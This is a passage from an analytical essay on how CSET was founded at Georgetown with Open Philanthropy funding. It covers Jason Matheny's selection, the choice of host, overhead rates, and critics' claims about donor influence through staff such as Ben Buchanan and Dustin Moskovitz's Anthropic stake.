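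Open Philanthropy awarded the grant about five months later. Its account gives no date for the first talks. Helen Toner said in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, published that July as *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), that she had spent the last six to nine months setting up the center, which puts the start between about October 2018 and January 2019. She had heard about the job while still living in China. Karnofsky also counted the grant among the foundation's 2018 recommendations, so the main decision had probably been made by the end of that year. The two sides may well have been talking while Matheny still ran IARPA, but these accounts don't confirm it.

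### Matheny's reasons for starting a think tank

Matheny left IARPA because his term ended. He could have taken another government post, but he wanted CSET to give his former colleagues the analysis he had lacked. He told Georgetown University that as an official he had made high-stakes decisions about which technologies the country should develop, which it should expect from others, and which needed safeguards, usually with less data and analysis than he wanted. Sometimes there was no time, sometimes he couldn't reach the right experts, and sometimes the technologists and analysts didn't work near each other.

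The move also followed advice Matheny had given in his 2017 talk. He recommended moving between government, industry, universities and nonprofits throughout a career, so that each could learn from the others. He also said that think tanks sometimes deeply influence an administration.

Matheny claimed that demand for AI analysis exceeded supply. He and Toner both had an interest in saying so, and neither offered a measure of the gap, but Toner gave some examples. Shortly before the July interview, she had testified to a congressional commission on economic and security relations with China. The questions it sent in advance were so close to CSET's unfinished reports that she took many of her answers from the drafts. She also described officials who had to react to many subjects at once and struggled to tell good analysis of AI from clichés.

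CSET's early work on immigration is an example of the detailed policy analysis they thought was missing. Many people in Washington knew that the United States wanted to attract AI experts, but far fewer had time to work out which visa rules stood in the way and how to change them, so one CSET researcher was doing that. Toner expected most of the center's value to come from having the time to work through specific options that officials could use, rather than from brilliant new ideas.

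Some people doubted that emerging technology and security needed a whole organization. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), Toner recalled that when the founders proposed one, people asked if they meant about four people. By 2025, she noted, RAND had a huge program in the same area, and another large Washington think tank had taken up translations and data visualizations, both central to CSET's approach. This suggests the demand was real, though the AI boom after 2019 surely created much of it.

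Matheny had changed careers over engineered viruses, but the center he opened focused on AI. The founders had considered biotechnology too. Toner explained that they thought the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which Open Philanthropy also funded, was already doing excellent work on it, and they didn't want to get in its way.

### What Open Philanthropy saw in him

Open Philanthropy gave three main reasons for backing Matheny, and thought he combined them "to a unique degree".

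Matheny had a good reputation among the people CSET wanted to advise. Open Philanthropy staff spoke to several leaders in defense, intelligence and policymaking and concluded that they respected him and considered him well informed and credible. The conversations were "on background", which generally means that the listener may use what was said but not name the speaker. That helps people speak frankly, but outsiders can't tell who was asked or whether anyone had doubts. There is also public evidence that he was respected. He had risen through IARPA to its top job, and Coats, who served a Republican president, praised his "visionary leadership" when he left.

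The foundation also considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology, and his record supports this. One IARPA program, with a budget of more than $50 million, developed ways to screen DNA synthesis orders for dangerous sequences. His IARPA checklist included a question about theft because, he told Statecraft, an agency should assume at least a 10 percent chance that even a closely guarded technology will be stolen. He also wanted research agencies to assign people to attack their own inventions, which they seldom did.

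But he was careful not to exaggerate AI's abilities. When CSET opened, he told Georgetown University that the AI systems of the time worried him because they were fragile, and that a student could break or fool most of them. He compared them to "digital Flubber", after the bouncing goo in a comedy film, and dismissed the idea that they would lead to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. An official who doubted that AI would be transformative could still have taken his concern about fragility seriously.

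Finally, Matheny and Open Philanthropy shared an interest in doing good cost-effectively. As evidence, Open Philanthropy cited his work with New Harvest, his years in global health and his contribution to *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, a World Bank publication.

### How small was the circle?

This last reason raises the question of whether Open Philanthropy simply picked someone it already knew. Matheny was well connected in effective altruism. He spoke at the movement's San Francisco conference in 2016 while he was running IARPA. In his 2017 talk he counted himself among effective altruists, saying "we" should be filling more government jobs. He sent listeners to 80,000 Hours for advice and invited them to contact him. Open Philanthropy did not mention these talks or his time at the Future of Humanity Institute in its description of the grant.

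He also reasoned as the foundation did. To show why junior budget officials matter, he told the same audience that a 10 percent chance of affecting a $10 billion decision is worth

0.10 × $10 billion = $1 billion

in expectation. The sum measures how much money someone might influence, not how much good that would do, and it leaves out sign uncertainty.

On the other hand, Matheny's standing in Washington came from his government career rather than from effective altruism. He had spent about a decade at an intelligence agency, including three years running it. Most donors looking for someone to lead a center on technology and security would have taken him seriously.

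Many former officials had experience comparable to Matheny's, and many effective altruists worried about extinction, but very few people fitted both descriptions. Open Philanthropy mentioned no other candidates. It seems fair to say that Matheny was chosen from within a small network, though he had earned his main qualifications outside it.

Open Philanthropy had to rely on the director's judgment, so it had good reason to want someone who shared its aims. But such a person may also share its mistakes. Reference checks could show that officials respected Matheny, but not whether he and Open Philanthropy were right about which risks mattered most.

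### The founding team

Matheny later said in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* that the people working on a project account for most of the difference between success and failure. For CSET, he hired mainly people with security experience and far fewer who had built AI.

Dewey Murdick and William Hannas were responsible for much of what made the center unusual. Murdick ran a data science team that gathered research papers, investment records, job advertisements and résumés for the analysts. Toner suspected that intelligence agencies had overlooked such material because it was public. Hannas had taught Chinese and Korean at Georgetown, then spent years reading open Chinese sources on science and technology for the CIA.

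Others knew how the government makes decisions about security. Jamie Baker had spent years as a judge and had also worked at the State Department and the National Security Council. Michael Sulmeyer had worked on arms control and cyber policy at the Pentagon, then run a cybersecurity project at Harvard. Ben Buchanan, who studied how states use cyber operations, already taught at the Walsh School. Tessa Baker, the director of operations, had consulted for several federal agencies.

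The team had less expertise in AI itself. Georgetown advertised that the team included people who had worked at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI, but their jobs there had been in strategy, policy and ethics. In July 2019 Toner told Wiblin and Harris that CSET still wanted to hire someone deeply familiar with machine learning research. In the meantime, it was asking two outside fellows at leading AI laboratories to check its work for silly mistakes.

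Toner, who had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI while at Open Philanthropy, knew the funder best. She had studied Mandarin during her nine months in Beijing, but she refused to call herself an expert on China. She also acknowledged that she had never worked in the US government and described her knowledge of machine learning as "advanced beginner" level. Her advantage was that she knew something about all three, which was often more than anyone else in a Washington meeting knew.

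She was also cautious about AI policy. She advised the commission on China not to think of AI as a rocket or an aircraft, whose secrets a country can protect, because most AI research was openly available. She also suggested replacing "artificial intelligence" with "advanced statistics" in a proposal to see whether it still made sense.

Toner's arrival strengthened CSET's link with Open Philanthropy, but it didn't make CSET a center for effective altruists. Most of the founders had come from government, law or universities. In 2025 she told ChinaTalk that she came from the AI safety community, but that most of her colleagues were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI would soon match human abilities across the board.

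### Would the center exist without Matheny?

In the same interview, Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, offered a theory that CSET "only exists because of Jason Matheny". He thought its funders had been completely unaware of the security risks of China's rapid progress in AI, and that it took an exceptional person whom they trusted to convince them to build a community around the subject. Schneider was speaking partly from experience, since he had spent years arguing that competition with China mattered and had found people unconvinced.

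Toner neither confirmed nor denied it, but said that people in AI misunderstood the rivalry with China when she entered the field around 2017. They would explain why AI research wasn't really a race, but American security officials were already organizing their work around competition with China, of which AI was only a small part. Her answer supports Schneider's memory of the time, but she didn't say how Open Philanthropy reached its decision.

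She had been more direct in 2019, when Wiblin and Harris asked how CSET got started. She thought the most important factor was Washington's demand for a better understanding of AI. She also cited Matheny's knowledge and contacts, and Georgetown's willingness to host the center. Her account was less dramatic than Schneider's, but as CSET's director of strategy she had good reason to emphasize demand for its work.

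Schneider probably overstated how little the funders knew. Open Philanthropy had been paying for research on the global politics of AI since 2017, and Karnofsky had wanted more institutions with policy expertise a year earlier. Its published case for the CSET grant also focused on accidents and poorly advised governments. If Matheny persuaded the foundation that China's progress was a danger in itself, the foundation left that out.

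Matheny's claim about trust was better supported. After years of mostly small grants for AI policy, Open Philanthropy said publicly that his leadership was a substantial part of the case for this one. Years later, when he was running RAND, it gave RAND $2.5 million to spend at his discretion. Without him, Open Philanthropy might still have funded a center in Washington eventually, perhaps a smaller one, but it seems unlikely that it would have made a grant of this size in January 2019.

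## Why the center went to Georgetown's Walsh School

Open Philanthropy published its reasons for backing Jason Matheny, but not for putting his center at Georgetown. The explanations come from Matheny, his colleague Helen Toner and the university, who all spoke after the decision and had little reason to criticize Georgetown.

### The reasons they gave

In an interview with Georgetown University, Matheny called its Washington location ideal for working directly with policymakers. That is a good reason to choose Georgetown over somewhere like Stanford or the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), but a weaker one to choose it over the city's many think tanks or other universities with campuses there.

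He also mentioned Georgetown's alumni, many of whom work in policy, though nobody offered figures on how many had relevant jobs. Joel Hellman, the Walsh School's dean, told The Hoya that the main attraction was the university's ties to Washington's defense, intelligence, legislative and regulatory communities, along with its networks in Asia and Europe. Hellman was describing other people's motives, and Matheny had not mentioned the foreign networks. But Toner, too, told Wiblin and Harris that Georgetown had connections to decision-makers in Washington, as well as "cachet" there for its work on security.

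The Walsh School's programs in Security Studies and in Science, Technology and International Affairs (STIA) particularly impressed Matheny. He said they had some of the country's leading security thinkers. They could also supply student researchers and train CSET's staff. Toner was about to start a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown when she gave her interview in July 2019.

Georgetown put more emphasis on ethics. In its launch announcement, the university cited its commitment to the ethical side of policy as a reason for its selection and promised that ethics would be a key focus of the center. Matheny also praised the university's strengths in ethics and law. But none of his three research streams was about ethics, and it was not among the goals Open Philanthropy listed, so it probably attracted the founders less than the announcement suggests. Legal expertise was more obviously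 useful, since CSET planned to study immigration and trade rules.

The last reason was Georgetown's new Initiative on Technology and Society, which would connect its existing centers on the social effects of technology. Matheny thought that some universities focused so much on technology that they missed its consequences. He expected CSET to complement the existing centers by adding a missing subject, security, to the initiative's discussions of law, policy and ethics.

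### Who chose Georgetown, and over whom

Georgetown announced that it had won the center over "a number of other top 25 universities". No public record appears to name them or explain how the choice was made. The others may have submitted proposals, had a few conversations or turned the center down.

There is no evidence that the founders considered Johns Hopkins, though it would have been an obvious candidate. It has a school of international affairs in Washington, and Matheny had earned his doctorate at the university, according to The Washington Post's *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* (2019).

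Most likely, the founders chose Georgetown and Open Philanthropy agreed. Matheny described what "drew us" to the university, and Hellman referred to "the group working on this". Toner told Wiblin and Harris that the founders "were able to find Georgetown as an institutional home", and stressed that the university was willing and the dean was excited. Her account sounds more like the founders were looking for a good host than choosing among competing universities, though it doesn't rule out competition. Open Philanthropy must at least have accepted the choice, because it recommended the grant to Georgetown.

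Personal connections may have helped. Ben Buchanan and William Hannas had both taught at Georgetown, and The Hoya lists two Georgetown degrees for Tessa Baker, the director of operations. None of the founders publicly gave these connections as a reason.

### What the Walsh School gained

CSET brought in experts whom the school would have struggled to hire on its own. Mark Giordano, the director of STIA, told The Hoya that it was very difficult to recruit faculty in AI and cybersecurity because industry wanted the same people. He called the center "a huge new injection of skill", and his program hoped it would lead to new classes. The Washington Post reported that CSET would start with about 15 staff and grow to 35. By its large renewal in 2021, it had more than 50 full-time staff.

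Hellman hoped the center would link new technology to the school's traditional strength in policy and help Georgetown prepare future leaders. When Open Philanthropy renewed its support, he told The Hoya that the school needed capacity like CSET's to understand where international affairs was going.

The benefit to students is better documented for research jobs than for teaching. Dewey Murdick, who succeeded Matheny, told the newspaper that over 70 students from the school had worked as research assistants on CSET's reports. In 2019 Hellman had said only that the newcomers "could" lecture or teach as adjunct faculty. Some surely did, but there is no public count of the classes they taught.

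### Overhead charges

Under its current rules, Georgetown charges much less overhead on foundation grants than on federal ones. According to Georgetown University's *Rates, Facts and Figures*, the usual rate for foundations is 15 percent of direct costs, but the university follows a sponsor's published rate if there is one. For a grant like CSET's, the 10 percent cap in Open Philanthropy's *Policy on Indirect Costs* would apply.

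These rates apply to direct costs rather than to the whole grant, so overhead at a rate of *r* takes up *r*/(1 + *r*) of the total. At 10 percent, a $55 million grant would leave $50 million for the center and $5 million for the university. The table shows the split at other rates. It is only an illustration, because the rates date from after 2019 or have no date, and the federal rate does not apply to some kinds of spending.

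| Overhead rate | Who uses it | Left for the center | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Open Philanthropy, as its cap for universities | $50.0 million | $5.0 million |
| 15% | Georgetown, for most foundations | $47.8 million | $7.2 million |
| 56% | Georgetown, for federal research on campus | $35.3 million | $19.7 million |

With overhead at 10 percent, Georgetown may have had to cover some of the center's office and administrative costs from other income. It could have avoided this by charging rent and administrators' time directly to the grant, if Open Philanthropy allowed it.

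An approved research center at Georgetown University receives an amount equal to 20 percent of the overhead on the grants it administers, under *Support for RICIs* (2021), the university's policy for research initiatives, centers and institutes. On $5 million of overhead, that would be $1 million. The center must have affiliated faculty, support original research, and renew its approval every three years.

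CSET is not among the five approved centers listed with the policy. It may never have applied and might have had trouble qualifying. Georgetown University's provost's office, in *Nurturing Groups of Researchers Who Want to Work Together*, excluded units that rely on a single funding source or are unlikely to last for many years. CSET gained a second funder in November 2019, but Open Philanthropy still supplied most of its budget.

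So Georgetown was willing to host a center that depended on one donor, though it later treated such dependence as a reason not to give a center this extra support. The Hoya reported that CSET relied on funding from outside organizations. None of these rules would require Georgetown to keep paying CSET's researchers if the grants stopped.

### Academic freedom, lobbying and gifts

Georgetown's faculty handbook promises free inquiry and "unconstrained publication". Georgetown University's *Faculty Rights and Responsibilities* applies this commitment to "all faculty (and professional librarians)". The passage does not mention other research staff, which matters for a think tank whose analysts are mostly not professors. Buchanan was clearly covered because he had a faculty post, but a research fellow with no teaching appointment had a weaker claim unless a contract or another policy provided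 one.

According to the handbook, tenured professors should help protect everyone who takes part in the university's research. That could help a CSET analyst in a dispute, but it is not the same as tenure. A researcher whose salary comes from a five-year grant has good reason to care whether the donor renews it, even if nobody interferes with a report.

Georgetown also restricts political work. Faculty are supposed to coordinate with its Office of Federal Relations before they lobby in their university role. Lobbying includes contacting legislators or their staff about specific legislation. The university cannot support candidates for office. CSET could still explain AI to Congress, but it would have been harder to campaign for a particular bill from Georgetown. These restrictions suited a center that promised nonpartisan advice, although an independent charity would also have faced federal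 limits on lobbying and a ban on supporting candidates.

Georgetown University's *Donor Gift Processing Policy* mostly protects the donor, by requiring the university to spend donated money on the purposes the donor intended. The policy's public summary does not cover which donors Georgetown should refuse or how much influence donors may have over research. The policy may not have applied to the CSET money, which came as a grant with its own agreement.

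That agreement mattered more. Tessa Baker told The Hoya in 2021 that Open Philanthropy could trust CSET to work toward the mission stated in it. An agreed purpose would stop Georgetown from spending the money on, say, a new dormitory. Depending on its wording, it could also give the funder a say in the center's direction, which made the promises about independence important.

### Would another kind of host have been better?

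Toner said that having Georgetown as a host made it much easier to get started. If Open Philanthropy had set up a free-standing nonprofit instead, the new organization would have had to incorporate, obtain tax-exempt status, appoint a board and arrange its own payroll and offices, although an existing charity could have handled the money in the meantime.

An independent center would also have had no reputation beyond that of its staff and donor, which could have made recruitment harder. Toner described joining a new organization as "a bit of a thrill ride" and thought Georgetown's name reassured people that CSET would settle down. But at an independent center, Matheny would have had more freedom over hiring and pay, with no dean above him.

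Open Philanthropy might also have had more control over a new nonprofit. It took a board seat when it funded OpenAI, and it could have asked for one at the nonprofit. A grant to one center was very unlikely to get it a seat on Georgetown's board. It is less clear whether a nonprofit would have cost less, because it would pay no university overhead but would have to buy the same services itself, and a small organization may pay more for them.

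A program inside an existing think tank would probably have been the quickest option. The Center for a New American Security, for instance, already had offices, contacts in Washington and grants from Open Philanthropy for Richard Danzig's work. Officials knew its name, and former officials were used to working at places like it. It might have charged more for overhead, though, since Open Philanthropy's 10 percent cap applies to universities.

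The drawback of joining an existing think tank is that CSET would have had to fit into someone else's plans. Toner told Wiblin and Harris that tight budgets made it hard for existing institutions to put resources into a new subject. Open Philanthropy's money would have solved that problem, but $11 million a year is a lot for a think tank to absorb, and its president might have wanted to use some of it for established programs. The center would also have inherited the host's political reputation and its other donors. Think tanks hire interns but usually have no degree programs, so training students would have been harder.

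The third possibility was a university with a stronger computer science department. MIT had announced a $1 billion College of Computing in October 2018, with $350 million from the financier Stephen Schwarzman, Higher Ed Dive reported. A center there would have had machine learning researchers nearby, with expertise that CSET lacked at first.

But MIT is about 400 miles from Washington. A Washington office would have solved that problem but separated the analysts from many of the computer scientists they had come to work with. MIT's name would have carried weight with officials and attracted technical staff, but Georgetown was probably a better place to recruit people with security experience. MIT would have had much the same formal control, and the overhead would have been the same under Open Philanthropy's cap. CSET might have received less attention from university leaders at MIT, since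 its grant was only 5.5 percent as large as the funding for the new college.

CSET mainly planned to work out practical policy options, which required some technical knowledge and a great deal of knowledge about the government. This lack of computer scientists therefore mattered less than it would have if CSET had planned to test AI systems or invent safety techniques, which would have made Georgetown a strange choice. CSET could hire data scientists or consult outside experts, whereas a university far from Washington would have found it harder to build up contacts like Georgetown's.

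A large existing think tank was probably the best alternative to Georgetown. It could have matched Georgetown on location and credibility, and perhaps moved faster. Georgetown's main advantages were its students and a dean who was willing to give a new center room to grow. As a university, Georgetown could also lend CSET's staff to the government. These advantages mattered because Open Philanthropy was paying CSET to train future officials as well as advise current ones.

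## The critics' case: one donor's money and people in government

The critics' best argument is that a donor can shape public policy just by choosing which people get an institution and leaving them to do what they already wanted to do. This argument doesn't depend on the donor giving instructions, and critics have not produced any from Open Philanthropy telling a CSET researcher what to write.

Different critics make different parts of this argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

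1. Open Philanthropy has firm views on AI, especially that future systems could cause a catastrophe, and most of its money comes from one couple.
2. It can create an institution that would not otherwise exist. It gave CSET its first $55 million and has remained its largest donor.
3. It can back a founder who shares its outlook, as it did with Jason Matheny. The founder then hires the staff, so the donor doesn't have to.
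4. Some of those staff move into government, where they help make policy instead of only advising on it.
5. They will tend to favor policies that the donor likes, even if nobody asks them to.
6. Voters can remove a president but not a donor, so one private fortune gains a say in public policy that nobody voted for.

CSET's assurance that it controls its own research does not address the critics' concern, because the influence would come through the choice of people. People mainly disagree about whether former CSET staff serve the donor's aims once they are in government, and whether doing so out of conviction would be wrong. There is little dispute about the money or about Matheny, since Open Philanthropy published its reasons for backing him.

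Some of the critics' best evidence comes from Matheny himself. In a 2017 talk, he urged effective altruists to take government jobs, and suggested stints of two or five years for those who didn't want a whole career there. For work on catastrophic risks, he recommended places including the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He took posts at both in 2021, as CSET announced.

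In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (September 2025), an unnamed former Defense Department official drew a sinister conclusion from the talk, speaking of infiltration and saying that Matheny had since been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who shared his fears about AI. A spokesperson for RAND, which Matheny now runs, replied that Matheny wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service and thought good policy analysis needed a wide range of views.

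An anonymous account of someone else's motives is weak evidence, and "infiltrate" is an odd word for career advice that Matheny gave openly. The talk shows that he wanted more effective altruists in government, but he hired CSET's founding team mainly for its security experience. This weakens the claim that a donor who picks the founder in effect picks the staff.

The critics also disagree about what the donor has achieved. The Fox News source complained that Matheny's circle wanted to restrict AI's growth. Jacobin's left-wing critique, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), accuses think tanks in the movement of treating AI as an arms race and pushing a hawkish policy on China. Someone could want both to regulate AI at home and to slow it down in China. But Open Philanthropy had named arms races as one of the dangers it hoped better advice would reduce, so if Jacobin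 is right about CSET's influence, the donor helped bring about something it had said it feared. That would be less surprising if Open Philanthropy had picked people it trusted and left them alone than if it had controlled the center.

### Politico's investigation

In October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation that Senator Ted Cruz later cited. It describes a network of fellows, think tanks and advisers that Open Philanthropy funded, and CSET is a fairly small part of it.

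Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy funded CSET almost entirely. He put its 2021 grants to the center at $42 million, while Open Philanthropy's own records show almost $47 million. He also reported that CSET's experts had testified to Congress about existential risk from AI, the risk that it could wipe out humanity or do comparable damage. Dewey Murdick, then the center's director, had testified on AI's long-term risks alongside a researcher from RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Tessa Baker, speaking for CSET, said that some of its researchers emphasized the harm AI was already doing.

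Much of the article is about a different organization, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became Horizon's first group of fellows. Some worked on AI or biosecurity for senators who were drafting AI legislation, and others in federal agencies. Horizon also placed fellows at think tanks, including CSET, but the fellows in Congress were not CSET researchers on loan.

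The ethics experts Bordelon quoted objected to the congressional fellowships. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman, thought paying them through Horizon looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that it had played no active part in screening, training or placing the fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. But in a 2022 document Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, and also that it valued ideological diversity.

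These objections don't apply to CSET in the same way. A fellow in a senator's office may help write a bill, but a CSET researcher who testifies can only try to persuade the senator. CSET's main donor has also been public since the center's launch. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that the network was "all kind of hidden". That may be a reasonable complaint about Horizon, but it doesn't fit CSET's grant, because Georgetown announced the grant itself.

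Venkatasubramanian also compared the network to one built by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, which he described as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding". This criticism doesn't depend on secrecy, so it does apply to CSET. The comparison also makes Open Philanthropy look less unusual, because other rich donors were doing the same thing.

Some of Bordelon's sources thought the network would help large AI companies, regardless of what its members believed. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, expected experts funded by Open Philanthropy to push for a law requiring companies to get licenses for advanced AI. She said only a few companies could meet the requirements, so licensing would entrench the leaders, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine replied that such rules would burden precisely those companies, because start-ups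 building less dangerous systems would not need a license.

Who is right depends on the details of the law. A license required only for the most powerful models would spare most small companies, but it could still keep a small company from catching up with the leaders. Bordelon named supporters of licensing who had Open Philanthropy funding, but they worked at RAND and the Center for a New American Security, not CSET. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing that June, saying it looked like picking winners.

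### Senator Cruz's letters

On 1 July 2024 Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Transportation. In his announcement, published by the committee as *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*, he presented the letters as the start of an inquiry into technology companies paying government staff.

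President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024 they had finished everything due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people for AI jobs. The small number of hires made Cruz suspect that the agencies might have borrowed the other workers they needed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the 1970 law that lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to the government.

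In the letter to the Department of Commerce, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released in full, Cruz wrote that Dustin Moskovitz "is paying the salaries of his fellows" in AI jobs at the National Security Council, the Department of Defense and the Department of Commerce. His source was a New York Post article from that March. He concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing Biden's AI policy from the inside. He asked the department to send, by 15 July, the name, title and duties of everyone working there under the Act, and copies of their agreements. The other three letters contain the same accusations and nearly the same requests.

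Cruz's conclusion goes further than his evidence. Moskovitz is a donor and a software executive, and Cruz did not explain how money from him amounted to influence by AI companies. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic might have supplied the link, but Cruz didn't mention it. He also didn't mention CSET, Georgetown, Matheny or Ben Buchanan, the CSET researcher who later became the critics' main example. His letters are best read as questions about the Act and Moskovitz's wider giving. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) describes a further letter from later that year, which was about a British research group.

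Cruz's complaint about secrecy was better supported. Agencies do not have to report these loans to the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) quoted a 2022 Government Accountability Office finding that OPM lacked the data to know how often agencies used the program. This makes it hard for outsiders to check how many CSET staff have entered government this way.

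Most use of the Act has nothing to do with AI donors. Cruz noted in his letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) that the agency wanted funding to help support 1,630 positions under the Act. Cui, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Governing by Assignment*, found that borrowed staff filled nearly one in eight of the foundation's full-time posts in 2022. They also found people on such loans in senior jobs, including the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and the national AI director. They think the Act helps agencies find experts they can't easily hire in the normal way, so critics should distinguish between a statistician who evaluates one program and someone who holds real authority.

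### How Ben Buchanan went from CSET to the White House

Buchanan's case was much closer to the CSET grant. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (April 2026) described his move using government records the newspaper obtained through the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny held several senior White House posts between March 2021 and June 2022. During that time he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring in Buchanan, who was running CSET's project on AI and cybersecurity, to help develop the administration's AI policy.

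The Act lets the two sides decide who pays. According to OPM's official guide, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, the agency can cover all, some or none of the cost, and the side that benefits more should normally pay the larger share. A loan can last up to two years and can be extended for two more.

In Buchanan's case the payments worked like this:

1. Georgetown lent Buchanan to the White House under a written agreement, which the Act's regulations require.
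2. Buchanan worked for the White House but remained a Georgetown employee.
3. Georgetown continued to pay his salary and benefits.
4. At the end of each month, the federal government reimbursed Georgetown.

Taxpayers therefore paid for Buchanan's government work. At most, Georgetown advanced the money for a few weeks, and it isn't clear whether the advance came from the CSET grant or from elsewhere in the university's budget. Cruz's description of the Act as a way for agencies to get talent "at no cost" does not fit this case. The law, in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, also allows staff to be lent without reimbursement. If Georgetown had lent Buchanan on those terms and used the grant to pay him, Open Philanthropy's money would have paid for a White House adviser, and the critics would have a much stronger complaint.

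Before Buchanan left, Open Philanthropy had still helped his career by funding the center where he ran a project. He could probably go back, since the OPM guide tells agencies to guarantee borrowed staff their old job or a comparable one. A critic could reasonably worry that someone who expects to return to a donor's center will avoid upsetting the donor. The worry is smaller for Buchanan than for most CSET staff, because he had taught at the Walsh School before the center opened.

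People on loan have to follow many of the ethics laws that bind other federal employees. According to the OPM guide, one of these laws bars them from working on matters in which they, their close family or an organization they are connected with has a financial interest. That would cover Georgetown's own interests but not obviously those of a donor to Georgetown, and the critics' concern is about the donor.

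Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He described the move as a leave from his professorship and pointed out that President Trump had also used the Act to hire AI experts. His statement about whom he answered to doesn't fully answer the critics, because their argument doesn't depend on anyone giving him orders.

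CSET says that its researcher Andrew Lohn made the same move, serving on the National Security Council staff as director for emerging technology under a similar agreement with the center. It does not say who paid him. Cui, Ho and colleagues recommend more public reporting on senior people who come in under the Act, so they would probably want closer scrutiny of jobs like these than of ordinary research posts.

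The critics' main example of what Buchanan did in government is the restriction of advanced chip exports to China. The Examiner called this one of his primary achievements and quoted the news site Semafor, which described him as one of the policy's "key architects". Jacobin went further, arguing that the October 2022 controls gave every sign that CSET had directed them, because White House officials from the center had written and spoken in favor of using export rules to slow China's progress in AI. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* tentatively traces the idea of using "choke points" in the technology supply chain to 2020 articles by Carrick Flynn and Saif Khan, then researchers at CSET.

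This is good evidence that CSET's ideas and people reached the government, which any think tank hopes for and CSET had promised from the start. It is much weaker evidence that CSET directed policy, since presidents usually hire people whose published views they like. Officials were also worried about Chinese technology well before the center existed, so they might have restricted chips without it.

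The records the Examiner described show that Matheny hired a colleague from the center he had founded, and how the government paid for the appointment. They do not show that Open Philanthropy or Moskovitz asked for the appointment or influenced Buchanan's work afterwards. The Examiner acknowledged that such ties do not mean CSET or its donors were dictating anyone's opinions, because donors often support people who already agree with them. It added that, according to some, this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates.

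### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

The most serious accusation is that Moskovitz stood to make money. In early 2021 he was a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic, a round that raised $124 million. Matheny and Buchanan joined the government around the same time. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls as important for national security. If the controls hold back Chinese competitors, they may make Anthropic more valuable. Moskovitz would then have profited from a policy that someone from a center he funded had helped write.

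In 2023, Bordelon listed other links between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, the grant investigator for CSET, was on Anthropic's board. Holden Karnofsky was married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Matheny had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's board. Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and RAND described Matheny as a "financially disinterested trustee".

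Anthropic did not exist when Open Philanthropy founded CSET, so Moskovitz can't have created the center to help the company. But he owned part of Anthropic while Buchanan was working on chip policy.

Moskovitz answered the charge in a statement to Politico in 2023, more than two years before the Examiner's article. He promised that any profit from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". Levine called it "misguided" to think that money motivated Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees. The Examiner reported that Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. The stake was reportedly worth about $500 million by then.

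Greed is not a very convincing motive here. Politico put Moskovitz's fortune at nearly $19 billion in 2023, and he and Cari Tuna had already given away billions. His Anthropic stake, even at its later value of $500 million, would have been less than 3 percent of that fortune, though it was about nine times CSET's founding grant. Although the transfer ended Moskovitz's personal gain, it came years after the first chip controls, and the charity will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well.

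Moskovitz also told Politico that his reasons for investing came from "the exact same place as our non-profit work", which he described as a concern for safety and security as transformative AI arrives. This is a good answer to the charge of greed, but it supports the critics' broader argument because, by his own account, his investment and his donations served the same beliefs about AI. CSET was among the largest of those donations.

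The link between Anthropic and Open Philanthropy may soon matter more than it did in 2021. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that many of the company's employees plan to give away much of their wealth. In September 2026, Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* named Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as one of the two organizations likely to handle most of the new money from AI fortunes. If Coefficient Giving keeps funding CSET, people who made their money at an AI company could end up paying for some of the advice Washington receives on regulating AI companies.

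## Whether the funder controls the research

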